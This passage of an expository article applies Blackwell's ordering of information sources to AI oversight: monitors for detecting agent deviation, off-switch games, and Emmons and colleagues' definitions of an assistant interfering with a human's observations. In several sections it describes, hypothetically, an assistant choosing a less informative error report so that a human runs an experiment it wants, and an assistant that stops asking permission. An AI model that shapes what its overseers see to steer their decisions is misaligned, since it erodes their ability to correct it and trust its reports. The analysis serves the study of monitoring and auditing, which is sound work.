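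With three or more states, the ordering is no longer a lattice. Bertschinger and Rauh prove this using two sources with three messages each. Each source now corresponds to a solid shape rather than a parallelogram. The faces of such a shape are always symmetric about their centres, but the overlap of these two shapes has triangular faces, so it doesn't correspond to any source. No single source therefore contains everything the two have in common. If an assistant replaces one detailed log with another, there may be no unique answer to what information the human kept.

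### Three or more states

Adding states also makes it less likely that two sources can be ranked. When both sources have two messages, the equations for two states are usually enough to determine the noise that would turn one source into the other. A third state adds an equation that this noise usually does not satisfy. If we chose the message probabilities for three states at random, the two sources would almost certainly be unranked.

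In Liu's example, an AI agent may work honestly or deviate from its instructions in one of two ways. Two monitors, here called X and Y, each show one of two messages. The table gives the chance that each monitor shows the first message.

| Monitor | Honest work | Deviation 1 | Deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| Y | 1/2 | 2/5 | 11/15 |

Y looks like a noisier version of X, because the deviations move its chances less far from one half. To test this, let *g* be the chance that noise leaves X's first message unchanged, and *h* the chance that it turns X's second message into the first. Honest work and deviation 1 give

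*g*/2 + *h*/2 = 1/2

*g*/5 + 4*h*/5 = 2/5

The only solution is *g* = 2/3 and *h* = 1/3. After deviation 2, this noise would produce the first message with probability 4/5 × 2/3 + 1/5 × 1/3 = 3/5, but Y produces it with probability 11/15. So no noise can produce Y from X in all three states.

A valid garbling exists for any two of the states alone. Honest work and deviation 2 require *g* = 8/9 and *h* = 1/9, while the two deviations require *g* = 38/45 and *h* = 13/45. An auditor who compared the monitors on two states at a time would find X better every time and could wrongly conclude that it was better overall.

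Liu's decision problem shows what the auditor would miss. All three states are equally likely. The human can let the agent continue, which pays 2 if it worked honestly, or restrict it, which pays 1 if it deviated in either way. Each choice pays 0 otherwise. Monitor X is useless for this choice because the two deviations shift its message probabilities by equal amounts in opposite directions. Its first message appears half the time after honest work and half the time after a deviation of unknown kind. The human therefore gets 2/3 on average whatever they do. With monitor Y, the shifts don't cancel completely, so the human can average 32/45 (about 0.71).

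This decision has only two actions, but a difference between two sources may appear only when there are three. Bertschinger and Rauh's example can be read as a repair problem in which one of three components, each equally likely, caused a failure. Half the time, the first log identifies the faulty component, and otherwise it is blank. The second log never identifies the faulty component, but always shows that one of the other two, chosen at random, is sound. The first log is at least as useful for every choice between two actions. Now suppose the human must pick one of the three components to leave unchecked, gaining 1 if it is sound and losing 5 if it is faulty. With the second log, they always pick the component shown to be sound and gain 1. With the first log, they gain 1 half the time, but otherwise they must guess and lose 1 on average, so their overall average is 0.

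Chen (2025) considers Blackwell's requirement too strict and studies an ordering based on choices between two actions in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order and the Lorenz Zonoid*. This ordering would rank the log that identifies the fault above the one that rules out a component. That is appropriate if the human will only face choices between two actions, but not if they may have to decide which of three components to skip.

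### Does repeated observation help?

The human might be able to check the installation several times. Repeated checks give new evidence only if their errors are independent given the state, so rereading the same log gives no new evidence.

In 1951, Blackwell asked whether several observations from one source could be more informative than the same number from another when single observations from the two sources cannot be ranked. In *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again* (2019), Mu, Pomatto and colleagues credit Stein, Torgersen and Azrieli with showing that this is possible.

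One of Azrieli's examples compares a log that is right 90% of the time with a report that reveals the truth half the time and otherwise shows "unclear". With one observation from each, they are unranked, because the log is better if a failed run loses 2 (an expected payoff of 0.35 against 0.25) and the report is better if a failed run loses 10 (0.25 against 0). With six or eight observations from each, the report ranks above the log. With seven or nine, they are unranked, because an odd number of log observations can't end in a tie, which helps the log. From ten onwards, the report always ranks higher.

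The report is better after enough checks because it leaves the human uncertain only if every check shows "unclear", and the probability of this halves with each check. With the log, the probability that the evidence points the wrong way falls more slowly, since each further check eventually multiplies it by about 0.6.

Mu and colleagues show how to predict such results when there are two states. They use *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. If μ(x) and ν(x) are the probabilities of message x in the two states, then the divergence for a positive number *t* other than 1 is

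R_t(μ‖ν) = 1/(*t* − 1) × log Σₓ μ(x)^*t* ν(x)^(1−*t*).

At *t* = 1 it is defined as a limit, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Larger values of *t* give more weight to messages that strongly favour the first state.

Taking *n* independent observations multiplies each of these divergences by *n*, so the number of observations doesn't change which source has the higher divergence. For each *t*, there is also a decision problem in which the source with the higher divergence is more valuable. A source that strictly outranks another after many observations must therefore have at least as high a divergence for every *t*, whichever state comes first in the formula.

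Mu and colleagues also prove that strictly higher divergences are enough for most pairs. They assume that there is a fixed limit on how many times likelier any message can make one state than the other, and that the strongest possible evidence for each state differs between the two sources. They note that only the lower-ranked source needs to meet this limit, so the theorem still covers the report that sometimes reveals the truth. For Azrieli's family of examples, they prove that comparing the divergences at *t* = 1/2 is enough, as Azrieli had conjectured. Using natural logarithms, that divergence is about 1.39 for the report and 1.02 for the log.

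They also show that other evidence can make unranked sources comparable. Under both assumptions, one source has strictly higher divergences than another if and only if there is some third, independent source that would make the first rank above the second when the human has the third alongside either one.

The error reports P and Q cannot be ranked, however many times the human checks them. One error from P proves that the installation failed, which repeated errors from Q never do. But a single check of Q can prove that the installation worked if it shows no error, while any number of error-free checks of P would leave that uncertain.

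For three or more states, Mu and colleagues conjectured that a similar set of conditions is sufficient. *Matrix majorization in large samples* (Farooq, Fritz and colleagues, 2023) proved that slightly stricter conditions are sufficient. It left open whether any pair of sources meets the original conditions but not the stricter ones.

Liu's monitors are such a pair. They meet the original conditions, but X doesn't outrank Y no matter how many observations are made, so the conjecture is false. Liu verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

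For each message, the proof divides its probability after each deviation by its probability after honest work. The two ratios are 0.4 and 1.6 for X's first message, and 1.6 and 0.4 for its second. Their product is 0.64 either way, so after *n* checks the two ratios for any sequence of messages from X have a product of 0.64ⁿ. If we plot each sequence as a point with its two ratios as coordinates, all the points lie on one curve. The curve is strictly convex, so any average of different points on it lies strictly above it.

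Y's second message has ratios of 1.2 and about 0.53, whose product is also 0.64, so a run of *n* such messages lies on the same curve. Adding noise to X averages its points, so it could produce this run only from sequences with exactly the same two ratios. That would require a power of 2 to equal a power of 3, which is impossible for any positive *n*. The theorem of Farooq and colleagues doesn't apply because one of its conditions requires X to have a strictly higher value than Y, and the two values are equal at the point where Y touches the curve.

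*Multivariate majorization of continuous statistical experiments* (Haapasalo, 2026) extends the approach of Farooq and colleagues to continuous signals. Its conditions, like theirs, are sufficient and almost necessary.

Some pairs of monitors can be ranked without repeated observations. Liu shows that if two monitors record the same underlying measurement, and the same random error process acts on one record for longer, that record is a garbling of the other even with a single observation.

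## Does the ordering still hold when others act on what they know?

Blackwell's theorem is about a person who decides alone. When others can respond to what that person knows, a more informative source can leave that person, and sometimes everyone, worse off.

### How more information can hurt

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described a case in 1971. Suppose a coin flip will leave one of two people with 10 and the other with 0. If they agree beforehand to pool the money, each is sure to get 5. Let the utility of a sum of money be its square root, so that both people dislike risk. Pooling gives each a utility of √5, about 2.24. Without pooling, each has an even chance of 10 or nothing, for an expected utility of √10/2, about 1.58.

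Suppose someone announces the result before the two sign their agreement. The winner then has no reason to share, so neither can insure against losing, and each person's expected utility, calculated before the announcement, drops from 2.24 to 1.58. The announcement would do no harm after they had signed, but each would give up as much as half of their 5 to keep the result secret until then, because a sure 2.5 has the same utility as the gamble.

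Good's proof that information cannot hurt assumes that people can ignore it. Here, both people would like to promise in advance to ignore the announcement, but the winner would not keep the promise.

In 1990, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir showed that learning something can leave a person worse off, even if no one else learns it. We can adapt their kind of example to the installation, which is equally likely to have worked or failed. Ana guesses aloud whether it worked, and Ben guesses after hearing her. If their guesses match, each gets 2. If they differ, whoever is right gets 6 and the other gets nothing.

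If neither has seen a log, Ben does best by contradicting Ana, which gives each of them 3 on average. If Ana has a perfect log and Ben knows that she has it, Ben copies her and each gets 2, because Ana would tell the truth and win 6 if Ben planned to contradict her. This is the only payoff possible in *equilibrium*, where nobody can gain by changing only their own plan.

Ana is worse off because Ben knows she has the log. If she had read it in secret, Ben would have gone on contradicting her, and she would have won 6 every time. Abraham Neyman made the point in 1991 that extra information cannot hurt a player if the other players don't know about it.

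Public information can also do damage by pushing beliefs past a threshold. Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, studies games in which pessimistic beliefs can trigger a permanent collapse, such as a bankruptcy. Suppose lenders withdraw from a firm if they think it has less than an even chance of being sound, and their withdrawal destroys it. If they put that chance at 60%, the firm survives without a report, but an accurate report will sometimes push their estimate below half. Kirk concludes that precise information makes collapse more likely near such a threshold, and that the players may prefer a garbled source. The argument works only when beliefs start on the safe side of the threshold. If the lenders put the chance at 40%, the firm fails without a report, so a report can only help it.

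### When the person choosing the source has other aims

People can also end up with a poor source because someone else chose it for their own purposes. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor designs the investigation, choosing which tests to order and which witnesses to call, and must report the result honestly. The judge knows how the investigation was designed.

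The judge always acquits without an investigation, and convicts 30% of the time with one that reveals the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three sevenths of innocent ones. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

No investigation could lead to convictions in more than 0.3/0.5 = 60% of cases, because the judge's posteriors must average 0.3 and the judge convicts only when the posterior is at least 0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge does what the prosecutor wants. Without that assumption, the prosecutor could still get as close to 60% as they liked with an investigation that implicated slightly fewer innocent people.

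The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Without it, the judge can acquit everyone and be right 70% of the time. With it, the judge is right in all the acquittals (40% of cases) and half the convictions (another 30%), which is also 70%. Even so, the investigation is strictly more informative than none, and a judge willing to convict at a 40% chance of guilt would benefit from it.

An assistant that wants the experiment to run, whether or not the installation succeeded, faces the same problem as the prosecutor. With the usual payoffs, its best choice is the earlier report P, which misses half the failures. When no error appears, the human's posterior is just high enough to justify running the experiment. If the human runs the experiment when indifferent, it runs 75% of the time, whereas it would run 50% of the time with a perfect log and never with a blank screen. Like the judge, the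 human gains nothing from the report on average.

Blackwell's ordering correctly places P between the blank screen and the perfect log. An auditor would find that the assistant had informed the human if the baseline were the blank screen, but had degraded the human's information if it were the perfect log.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that bringing the two parties' preferences closer together can reduce how much the sender communicates, so we can't assume that a better-aligned assistant will always choose a more informative log. If the human and the assistant have the same payoff, as in an assistance game, the prosecutor's motive disappears. But each may still know things that the other doesn't, which makes comparing their information more complicated.

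### Why we can't rank each party's signal separately

Suppose the experiment runs only if the human and the assistant both approve it. They share the usual payoff and can agree on a plan in advance, but they can't talk after seeing their signals. Each has a log that is right 75% of the time.

If both see the same log, the best they can do is follow it, for an average payoff of 0.125. If they have separate logs with independent errors, they can choose to run the experiment only when both logs show success. This happens after 56.25% of successful installations and 6.25% of failed ones, so their average payoff is about 0.22. The payoff is higher because when one log wrongly shows success, the other often correctly shows failure.

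Independent errors can also be worse. Suppose instead that each party must say whether the installation worked, and they get 1 only if both are right. They succeed 75% of the time with the same log, but only 56.25% of the time with separate logs. A ranking of individual logs would treat the two arrangements as equal, because each party's log is right 75% of the time in both, even though each arrangement is better for one of these two tasks.

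In an even more extreme case, the signals are useful only in combination. Suppose the installation works exactly when the driver version matches the machine. The assistant sees whether the driver is old or new, the human sees whether the machine is old or new, and all four combinations are equally likely. The state depends only on whether the two observations are the same or different (an *exclusive-or*). Neither party learns anything about the installation from their own observation, because the other is still equally likely to match or not, but the two observations together determine the state.

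Treating the two signals as one source and applying Blackwell's definition to the pair does not avoid the problem. Any table that converts the pair of signals into a new pair without using the state would then count as a garbling. One such table replaces both signals with "match" or "no match", depending on whether the driver matches the machine. This discards information in Blackwell's sense, because the parties no longer see the versions themselves, but both parties now know whether the installation worked.

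In the game where both must agree, the original observations are worth 0.25. The best plan is for each party to agree only if they see "new", so the experiment runs in a quarter of cases and works every time it runs. After the supposed garbling, both know the state and get 0.5. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) use an example like this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* to show that arbitrary noise can raise the payoff of two cooperating parties. The new signals help because the process that creates them in effect passes messages between the parties.

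### Coordinated garbling

We can rule out such hidden messages by requiring the noise added to each party's signal to depend only on that signal. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, compare information structures by the highest payoff that players with a common interest can get from them. They show that players do at least as well with one structure as with another in every such game exactly when the second is a *coordinated garbling* of the first.

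To make a coordinated garbling, we start with a random draw that does not depend on the state or on anyone's signal. The draw selects one noise table for the human and one for the assistant. Each table is then applied separately to that party's signal. If draw *i* has probability *qᵢ*, the human's signal *h* and the assistant's signal *a* become *h′* and *a′* with probability

G(h′,a′|h,a) = Σᵢ *qᵢ* Hᵢ(h′|h) Aᵢ(a′|a).

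Here Hᵢ is the human's noise table and Aᵢ is the assistant's. The process that compares driver and machine does not have this form, because the human's new signal depends on what the assistant saw.

Such noise can't help the parties because they can imitate it, as one person could. If they have the original signals, they can agree on a random draw in advance, and each can use it to add the prescribed noise to their own signal and then act as they would have on the garbled one. This gives the same average payoff as the garbled structure. They don't need to make the draw, since at least one of its possible results must do at least as well as the average, and they can agree to use that one.

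For the converse, we can reuse the argument from Blackwell's theorem. The action pattern now gives the probability of each *pair* of actions in each state. If the parties can use a shared draw, they can mix any two joint plans, so the patterns available under the original structure form a convex set. Any structure that is not a coordinated garbling of the original allows some pattern outside this set. The separating numbers then give a common payoff for which the parties do better with that structure than with the original.

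This equivalence would fail without the shared draw. Suppose the human and the assistant both see the same coin toss, which is unrelated to the installation. The toss cannot raise their best payoff above what they get with blank screens, because they could agree to always follow the better of their plans for heads and tails. But noise added independently to two blank screens can't produce two matching coin tosses. Requiring independent noise would therefore rank the coin toss and the blank screens as unequal, although they are equally good for every common payoff.

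So Blackwell's theorem extends to players who share a payoff and use the best joint plan, as long as we compare their signals jointly. Sharing a payoff is not enough by itself, because two players can get stuck in a bad equilibrium that neither can escape alone. In the game where both must agree, for example, neither player can start the experiment if the other always refuses, however good their logs are.

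### Comparisons for other kinds of games

When players have different payoffs, a source can help one and hurt another, so we first have to decide what "better" means. Economists have defined it in several ways.

*Comparison of Information Structures* (Gossner, 2000) compares information structures by the outcomes they make possible. One structure is *richer* than another if it can produce every correlated equilibrium that the other can, in every game. In a *correlated equilibrium*, players base their actions on signals that may be related, and no player gains by being the only one to deviate. A traffic light, for example, can help drivers avoid each other even if it gives them no information about the road.

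The test is whether the players can use their signals from the first structure to "faithfully" reproduce the signals they would have had from the second. Each player must do this separately, without gaining extra knowledge of what the others will do, because that knowledge could give them a reason to depart from the equilibrium. A richer structure can make everyone at least as well off as the other, but the players may not play the equilibrium that achieves this.

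In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, extra information can't hurt the player who receives it. The game's value to a player is the average payoff they can guarantee whatever their opponent does, and a player with an extra signal can still use any plan they had before. An extra signal for the opponent can lower that guarantee but can't raise it.

Marcin Pęski used these two effects in 2008 to extend Blackwell's comparison to zero-sum games. To test whether a player does at least as well with structure L as with structure M in every zero-sum game, he checks whether garbling the player's signal in L can produce the same structure as garbling the opponent's signal in M. The first garbling can't help the player and the second can't hurt them, so if both produce the same structure, the player must do at least as well with L as with M. When a change improves both players'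 signals, there is usually no general answer about who benefits.

*The Large Space of Information Structures* (2019) defines the distance between two structures as the most that replacing one with the other can change the value of a zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1, and recovers Pęski's result from this distance. It also describes an infinite sequence of structures in which the players get more and more information, yet any two structures are at least some fixed distance apart. We would expect a single decision maker's improving information about a finite set of states to converge, but with two players, what each knows about the other's knowledge can keep changing. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020) extends the zero-sum comparison to continuous signals.

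Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, ask which outcomes are possible if the players have at least the given information. Adding to this information then rules outcomes out, because players who know more will reject more of the actions that don't suit them.

The logging problem shows this with a single player. Suppose an auditor knows that the human has no log but may have other evidence. If the human chooses well, they may run the experiment after failures up to half as often as after successes. With report P, they reach this limit, running it after every success and half the failures. If the auditor instead knows that the human has a perfect log, a human who chooses well must run the experiment after every success and never after a failure.

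Bergemann and Morris call their test *individual sufficiency*. Structure L is individually sufficient for structure M if we can generate the signals of both together so that a player who has their own L signal learns nothing more from their M signal about the state or the other players' L signals. If L passes this test, then in any game, M allows every outcome that L allows.

Individual sufficiency and coordinated garbling can disagree. In the example with the driver and the machine, individual sufficiency ranks a pair of blank screens as high as the two observations, because neither the driver nor the machine can learn anything about the installation from its own observation alone. But when both must agree, the observations are worth 0.25 to them and blank screens are worth nothing. Both rankings are right, but for different questions. Bergemann and Morris allow for additional signals, which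 could always include the missing observations, so anything possible with the observations is also possible with blank screens. A designer who wants to know how well a human and an assistant can do with only the signals they have needs coordinated garbling.

An auditor might also know an upper limit on what players could have seen. In *Robust Predictions with Bounded Information*, Brooks, Du and Haberman (2024) identify when such a limit restricts only which outcomes are feasible and adds no new conditions on what players are willing to do. For example, a human with nothing better than an 80% log can't run the experiment after every success and avoid it after every failure, whatever their payoffs.

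### One announcement to several people

In *Comparison of Oracles*, Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang (2025) keep the players' private information fixed and compare outside parties, called *oracles*, who make public announcements. An oracle may be unable to distinguish some states, but it can choose how much to reveal about those it can distinguish. One oracle *dominates* another if, in every game and however the second makes its announcements, the first can make announcements that lead to exactly the same set of equilibrium outcomes.

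The main example has two banks, each of which must refinance its short-term loans today or tomorrow. Funding is cheap on one day and expensive on the other, and the banks raise each other's costs if they choose the same day. One oracle is a market survey that can reveal which day is cheap. The other is a detailed reading of a central bank's statement that can reveal something about the wider economy.

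If the survey reveals the cheap day, both banks choose it and each makes $10 million. The reading of the statement can produce the same outcome if the oracle reveals everything. But the oracle can also publicly reveal only which of two economic scenarios holds. Because the banks start with different knowledge, Bank 1 can combine this with its own model to work out the cheap day, while in some states Bank 2 learns nothing from it. There is then an equilibrium in which Bank 1 makes $17.5 million on average and Bank 2 makes $4.5 million, which the survey can't produce.

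If oracles don't randomise, one oracle dominates another exactly when, for every announcement rule the second might use, the first has a rule that leaves each player knowing the same thing once they combine the announcement with their private information. An oracle can dominate another even if it distinguishes fewer states. Suppose a reader already knows whether a fault is in the disk or the driver, and there are two possible driver faults. A log that flags only one of the two driver faults is as useful to that reader as a log that also separates disk from driver faults.

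Random announcements make the comparison stricter, and the result then depends on *common knowledge components*. A component is a smallest set of states such that everyone knows the true state is in it, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. If all the states form a single component, one oracle dominates another exactly when it can distinguish every pair of states that the other can.

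When there are several components, an oracle may be unable to distinguish a state in one component from a state in another. It must then use the same message probabilities for both, so what it reveals in one component limits what it can reveal elsewhere. Lagziel and colleagues call a closed chain of such connections an *information loop*. They characterise dominance fully for two components but leave the general case open.

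An assistant that writes one log for a whole team is in a similar position to an oracle. An auditor would need to know what each reader already knows to tell whether a change to the log has reduced anyone's information. Predicting the consequences of the change would also require knowing what the readers know about one another.

### More information and less control

In the examples with a shared payoff, better signals allow a better joint plan, which may also change who makes the decisions. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) gives a simple model of this. A robot can take an action at once, ask the human for permission, or switch itself off. The human knows their own preferences and the robot doesn't. If the human is rational and asking doesn't itself lower the payoff, the robot has no reason to avoid asking, because the human will approve the action exactly when it is good.

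Garber and colleagues change this model by giving both parties private information. If the assistant knows nothing useful that the human doesn't, it can still ask every time without lowering the payoff. If the human knows nothing useful that the assistant doesn't, the assistant never needs to ask. The results are less predictable when each knows something useful that the other doesn't.

Garber and colleagues apply the theorem of Lehrer and colleagues to this game. They state that a first information structure allows at least as high a payoff as a second in every partially observable off-switch game if and only if the second is a coordinated garbling of the first. The "if" half follows directly, because all these games have a common payoff.

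The "only if" half is too strong for off-switch games alone. In these games the action either goes ahead or doesn't, so there are only two possible outcomes, while the general theorem allows any number of actions. The earlier repair example is a counterexample. One log identified the faulty component half the time, while the other always ruled out one of the sound components. Suppose the assistant sees nothing and the human has one of these logs. The log that sometimes identifies the fault is at least as good in every off-switch game, because it is at least as good for every choice between two actions, but the other log is not a garbling of it. The half of the theorem that matters here still holds, so giving either party more information can't lower the best payoff they can achieve together.

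Their main example shows that it can still lead the assistant to ask less often. A human wants to delete some files, and an assistant has code that could do it. The human's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely. The assistant sees the code's type but not the operating system's version. It can run the code, ask the human, or drop the task. Running the code has the payoffs below, and not running it gives 0.

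| Version | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only the first digit of the version, and so can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. The best plan is for the assistant always to ask and for the human to approve only version 2.0. This gives an average of (3 + 3)/6 = 1. Running type A code without asking would be worse, because it would gain 1 on version 1.0 but lose 2 on version 1.1.

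Suppose the human now sees the full version number. This is strictly more informative than seeing only the first digit, which is a garbling of the full number. If the assistant still asks every time, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the code would gain 1 or lose 5, and approve on the other two. The average payoff is (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6.

They can do better if the assistant runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. The human then knows that any request is about type B, and approves it on versions 1.1 and 2.0. Type A code contributes 1 − 2 + 3 = 2 and type B code contributes 3 + 3 = 6, so the average is 8/6 = 4/3. The code now runs in every case except the one that would lose 5.

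The gain comes from what the human can infer from a request. When the assistant asks about everything, a human on version 1.0 doesn't know which type of code they are approving and has to refuse both. When it asks only about type B, the human can refuse the dangerous code without blocking the useful type A code. Garber and colleagues describe asking as implicit communication, because whether the assistant asks can carry one bit of information about what it has seen.

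If the assistant could tell the human the type of code, the human would run the code only in the four cases where it helps, for an average of 10/6 = 5/3. The table compares the three situations.

| What the human knows when deciding | Best payoff if the assistant must always ask | Best payoff overall | How often the assistant asks in the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digit of the version | 1 | 1 | Always |
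| Full version number | 7/6 | 4/3 | Half the time |
| Full version number and type of code | 5/3 | 5/3 | Can be always |

Letting the assistant communicate more can make it ask the human less often. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can report everything it has seen, there is a best plan in which it always asks. But when it can send only a limited number of messages, raising that limit can make it ask less. The full version of their paper shows that one extra message can take the assistant from always asking to asking with a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Restricting what the assistant can see may also make it ask less often.

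These results concern the best possible joint plans in a single round, with a rational human and no penalty for requests. Garber and colleagues prove that finding such a plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for every large case. The results leave open how often examples like the file deletion game arise in practice. A human who ignores what a request reveals may get a lower payoff when they have more information. The example shows that giving people more information doesn't guarantee them more control, even under favourable assumptions, but not that it usually reduces their control.

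Whether we should worry about the loss of control depends on what the payoff includes. If it includes everything the human cares about, they should prefer the plan that earns 4/3, even though the assistant then runs code on version 1.0 that they would have refused if it always asked. But Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in such a model may leave out some of a person's preferences. Someone might want to decide for themselves what runs on their machine, or might not trust the assistant's estimate of the payoffs. Asking every time lowers the average payoff by 1/6 and adds a request in half of all cases, so it is worthwhile if the human values each extra request at more than 1/3.

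An auditor who applied Blackwell's ordering to the human's view of the operating system would correctly record an improvement when the full version number appeared, but would miss that the assistant had stopped asking the human about half of the code it ran or considered running. To detect that change, the auditor would also have to record which decisions the human still gets to make.

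## How has the ordering been used to define an AI's interference?

Emmons and colleagues apply Blackwell's ordering first to single actions that an assistant could take, and then to policies. The two comparisons can give different results for the same behaviour, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can learn something from its choice of action.

### Interference by a single action

Under the first definition (Definition 3.2), an action interferes with the human's observations if the assistant could have taken another action that

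- has the same effect on the state and on the immediate payoff, and
- gives the human a strictly more informative signal about the state, whatever the human does at the time.

In the logging problem, an AI interferes if it installs CUDA with logging off. Switching logging on first would not change the chance of success or the immediate payoff, but it would give the human a perfect log, which is strictly more informative than a blank screen.

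Logging was off by default, so the assistant interferes here by not turning it on. Interference is measured against what the assistant could have shown the human, not what the human would have seen without the assistant. The idle AI in the phone book example therefore also interferes if reading aloud wouldn't change the payoffs. If listening took up the human's time, the payoffs would differ, and staying silent would not count as interference.

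The first condition exists because an assistant often has to choose between keeping the human informed and getting on with the work. But it requires the two actions to be exactly equivalent. If switching logging on left the pair even 0.001 worse off, leaving it off would not count as interference, although the log is worth 0.5.

In an appendix, Emmons and colleagues list three cases that the definition misclassifies, which they treat as minor. One arises because the definition compares actions only one at a time. Suppose a quiet installer picks one of two disks at random and shows nothing, while two other commands each install to a particular disk and show a full log. Using the quiet installer doesn't count as interference, because neither command has the same effect. But the assistant could have tossed a coin to choose between the two commands, which would have had the same effect and given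 the human a log. They note that the definition can easily be extended to such mixtures without changing any of their results.

Another case comes from the words "whatever the human does". Suppose the human could close the terminal during the installation. They would then see nothing whether logging was on or off, so switching it on would not be more informative for *every* human action, and leaving it off would no longer count as interference. Whether the AI is interfering can then depend on an action that no sensible person would take. To avoid this, we would have to assume that the human is at least somewhat rational, but Emmons and colleagues say it isn't clear which actions to rule out.

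The definition also ignores what the human already knows. If the human has seen which version of Linux the machine runs, and the version can't change, an assistant that stops it from appearing again may still count as interfering. Conversely, an assistant that can't show both could replace a useful new message with the Linux version and not count as interfering, because the definition treats the version as new information and so ranks neither signal above the other. Comparing signals only across the states that the human still considers possible would correct both mistakes, but it would require keeping track of everything the human has seen, which Emmons and colleagues consider too cumbersome for a basic definition.

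### The software list

A policy interferes at the *action level* if it has any chance of leading the assistant to take an interfering action. The paper's main example shows that such a policy can be what the human needs.

A human wants to install one of ten versions of CUDA, some of which don't work with the other software on the machine. The human asks the machine for a list of available versions. The list shows the human which versions are available, while an AI assistant sees only which are compatible. The human gets a payoff of 1 for installing a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise. The assistant can't send messages, but it can remove any versions from the list before the human sees it. It therefore has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, including removing nothing.

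In the formal version of the example, at least one version is always both available and compatible, and all such combinations are equally likely. If the assistant removes nothing, the human guesses among the available versions and picks a compatible one about 53% of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, every remaining version is compatible, so the human always gets a payoff of 1.

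Removing the incompatible versions still counts as interference at the action level. Suppose the assistant removes versions 3 and 7. Anyone with the full list could cross out 3 and 7 without knowing which versions are compatible, so the shortened list is a garbling of the full one. The full list is not a garbling of the shortened one, because nobody can tell from the shortened list whether version 3 was available. The same reasoning applies to every action except removing nothing.

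### From actions to policies

This comparison treats the removal of versions 3 and 7 as if it would have happened in every state, but the assistant removed them because they were incompatible and would have removed others if the facts had been different. A human who knows this can infer that every version still on the list works.

To take this into account, we have to include the assistant's policy in the information structure. Suppose that in state s the assistant observes z with probability P(z|s), and then takes action a with probability π(a|z). If O(x|s,a) is the probability that the human sees signal x after that action, then the human's information structure is

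P(x|s) = Σ_z Σ_a P(z|s) π(a|z) O(x|s,a).

The action now varies with the state. A garbling must add its noise without reference to the state, so nobody could produce the filtered list from the full list alone. The table shows this for a list with only two versions, both available.

| Compatible versions | Full list | Filtered list |
|---|---|---|
| Only version 1 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Only version 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
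| Both | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

The filtered list distinguishes three cases that look the same on the full list. But when the filtered list shows only version 1, the human can't tell whether version 2 is incompatible or unavailable, as they could from the full list. So neither list is a garbling of the other.

The second definition (Definition 4.6) applies the ordering to these larger tables. A policy interferes at the *policy level* if, at some time step, the assistant could have followed a different rule that has the same effect on the state and the immediate payoff but gives the human a strictly more informative signal, whatever policy the human follows. The comparison covers only states that can arise. Emmons and colleagues conclude that filtering the list interferes at the action level but not at the policy level.

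That conclusion is correct if it is possible that no available version works, because filtering already uses the empty list for that case. But if some available version always works, the filtered list is never empty, so the assistant could use an empty list to mean "only version 1 is compatible". A human who knew this code would still know to install version 1, and would also learn that all the other versions are incompatible. This rule is strictly more informative than plain filtering, so plain filtering does interfere at the policy level under the definition as written.

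The policy-level definition is this demanding because it counts every missed chance to inform the human, including through physical actions. In another example from the paper, an assistant knows that a door is locked, and the human would learn this too by watching it try the door. Trying the door has the same effect on the world as standing still, since the door stays shut either way. An assistant that stands still is therefore interfering at the policy level.

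The action-level definition would not count this as interference. Trying an unlocked door would open it, so "try the door" and "stand still" don't have the same effect in every state. But a *rule* of trying the door only after learning that it is locked has the same effect as a rule of never trying it. Similarly, in the logging problem, an assistant that has seen the installation fail could start a harmless program that needs CUDA, so that an error appears on the human's screen.

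### When does an assistant have to interfere?

The assistant in an assistance game shares the human's payoff. If it also has no private information, meaning that the human's observations determine everything the assistant observes, it never has to interfere at the action level. Theorem 4.2 of the paper states that every such game has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant takes no interfering actions. In this pair, the human can also take what they see at face value. For example, if a thermometer shows 37 degrees, they can treat that as the temperature without wondering whether the assistant chose the number as a message.

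The proof starts with any optimal pair of policies and removes the interference from it. Neither party needs to randomise when they share a payoff, so we can assume each policy is deterministic. Whenever the assistant's policy calls for an interfering action, the assistant instead takes the more informative equivalent, and the human adds the noise themselves. The human knows when to do this because they see everything the assistant sees and can work out what it would have done. They then respond to the noisy signal as they did before, and the pair gets the same payoff.

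In a game with several rounds, the human would also have to remember the noisy signals they generated earlier, which the model doesn't allow. Emmons and colleagues solve this by having the human draw a possible set of earlier noisy signals at each step, with the right probabilities given what they have seen and done so far. The human then takes each action with the same probability as if they had remembered the original signals.

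The software list shows why the theorem assumes that the assistant has no private information. The human would have to cross out the incompatible versions to produce the filtered list from the full one, but they don't know which ones those are. The assistant can avoid interfering only by leaving the list alone, which earns an average of 0.53 instead of 1. The assistant therefore takes interfering actions in every optimal pair for this game (Proposition 4.4). The human doesn't have to decode anything, because picking any version on the list is also the best response to a full list.

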